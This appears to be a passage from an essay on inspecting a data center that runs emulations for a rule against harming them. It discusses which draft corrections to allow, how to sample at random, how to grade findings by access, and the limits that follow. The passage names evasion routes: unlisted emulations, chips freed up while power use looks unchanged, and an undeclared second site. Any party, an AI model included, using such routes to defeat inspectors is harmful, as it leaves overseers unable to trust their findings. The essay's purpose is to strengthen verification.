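The operator receives a draft of the inspectors' report and asks for three changes. First, it shows that two of the 14 emulations reported as over the cap only seemed to exceed it, because a software update had reset a clock. The inspectors confirm this from the chips' own counters and lower the number to 12. Second, the operator asks them to remove a figure that a rival could use to work out how fast its emulations run. The inspectors move the figure to a confidential annex, so outsiders can no longer check that part of the calculation. Third, the operator asks them to leave out the refusal, and the inspectors decline.

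*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar terms for audits of AI companies, under which the companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Showing the operator a draft could also let it guess who complained, so the inspectors describe the test of the technician's team only in the annex, which the operator doesn't see. The operator therefore can't correct mistakes in that part.

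### Three possible findings

| Finding | Access it requires | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Breach shown | Enough to prove one violation and rule out innocent explanations | 12 emulations exceeded the running-time cap |
| No breach found in what was seen | A complete list, a random choice, and a working test of everything chosen | Pain rule, for 9,600 emulations |
| Unable to determine | None; it applies when inspectors lacked the access or evidence for either of the other findings | Pain rule, for the 400 emulations on the bank's work |

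Inspectors can show a breach after seeing very little of a site, if what they see is conclusive. A finding of no breach requires much more access and still proves less. IPPC warns that sampling can show, with a stated confidence, only that an infestation is below a certain level, never that the pest is absent. In this inspection, if the operator had been hurting 140 or more of the 9,600 emulations, the two-stage test would have had at least a 95 percent chance of confirming at least one case. If it had been hurting 50, the inspectors would have missed all of them about one time in three.

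The IAEA can tolerate that sort of uncertainty because it doesn't need to catch every small violation. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency aims to find at least one falsified item when the falsified items add up to a "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for a bomb. The pain rule has no such threshold, because hurting even one emulation breaches it.

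An operator would naturally present "no breach found" as an acquittal. In Tucker's scenario, Erehwon's deputy foreign minister tells the OPCW's Executive Council that the inspectors found no credible evidence, calls the inspection request frivolous, and demands punitive damages and compensation for lost profits. Anyone who quotes the finding should therefore quote it in full, as "no breach found in what was seen."

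### Why the report should grade access

A clean result is weaker evidence when inspectors had less access, so their report should state how much access they had for each rule and each group of emulations. The IAEA already adjusts its conclusions to reflect its access. For 2024, it drew the broader conclusion, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, for 75 states. For 61 others with an Additional Protocol, its staff could vouch only for the material the states had declared.

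The agency's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), assesses the program item by item. Inspectors had just visited the Bushehr power plant, but they could not confirm whether any work on separating plutonium was under way at three other facilities, or whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. Six days later, in a resolution with the same title, the IAEA's Board repeated that Iran's failure to cooperate broke its agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The inspectors in the invented case can likewise conclude both that the operator broke its duty to give access and that whether it hurt the 400 emulations remains unknown.

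Grading also shows readers how far a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. The independent evaluator METR does this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. METR lists the non-public material its reviewers received and tries to mark the conclusions that depend on it.

Brundage and colleagues would likewise grade AI audits, and only an audit at the highest of their four levels could rule out serious deception by the company. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. By that standard, the finding on pain might lapse with the operator's next software update. A low grade would be unfair to an honest operator with a real secret to keep, but omitting it would mislead everyone else.

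### What the percentages depend on

All these percentages assume that the operator's list of running emulations is complete. If the operator leaves 50 off, no sample from the list can include them. Inspectors can compare the list with the hall's total computing time, which Baker and colleagues would measure with electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. But 50 emulations would use only about half a percent of the total. Baker and colleagues also warn that a company might do its declared work with fewer chips while its power use looked the same. An operator could then run unlisted emulations on the freed chips.

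The choice of emulations also has to be random. The two sides can each commit to a secret number, reveal both, and use the sum to pick names from the list. They should pick individual emulations rather than whole racks of servers, even though testing whole racks would save time. Suppose the hall has 100 racks with 100 emulations each, and all 100 victims are on one rack. Testing 300 emulations picked individually gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one victim, while testing everyone on three randomly chosen racks gives a 3 percent chance. Neither side should be able to demand another draw because it dislikes the result. The plant standard forbids repeat sampling without a technical reason, and because the test wrongly flags some emulations, an inspector who kept drawing new samples would keep finding suspects.

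The last assumption is that the operator has no undeclared site. If it moved every emulation it was hurting to a rented hall, those left behind could all pass a thorough inspection. A dishonest operator would have more reason to do this as inspectors got better at checking declared data centers. Inspectors should therefore name the building they inspected in their findings and make no claim about the operator's conduct elsewhere.
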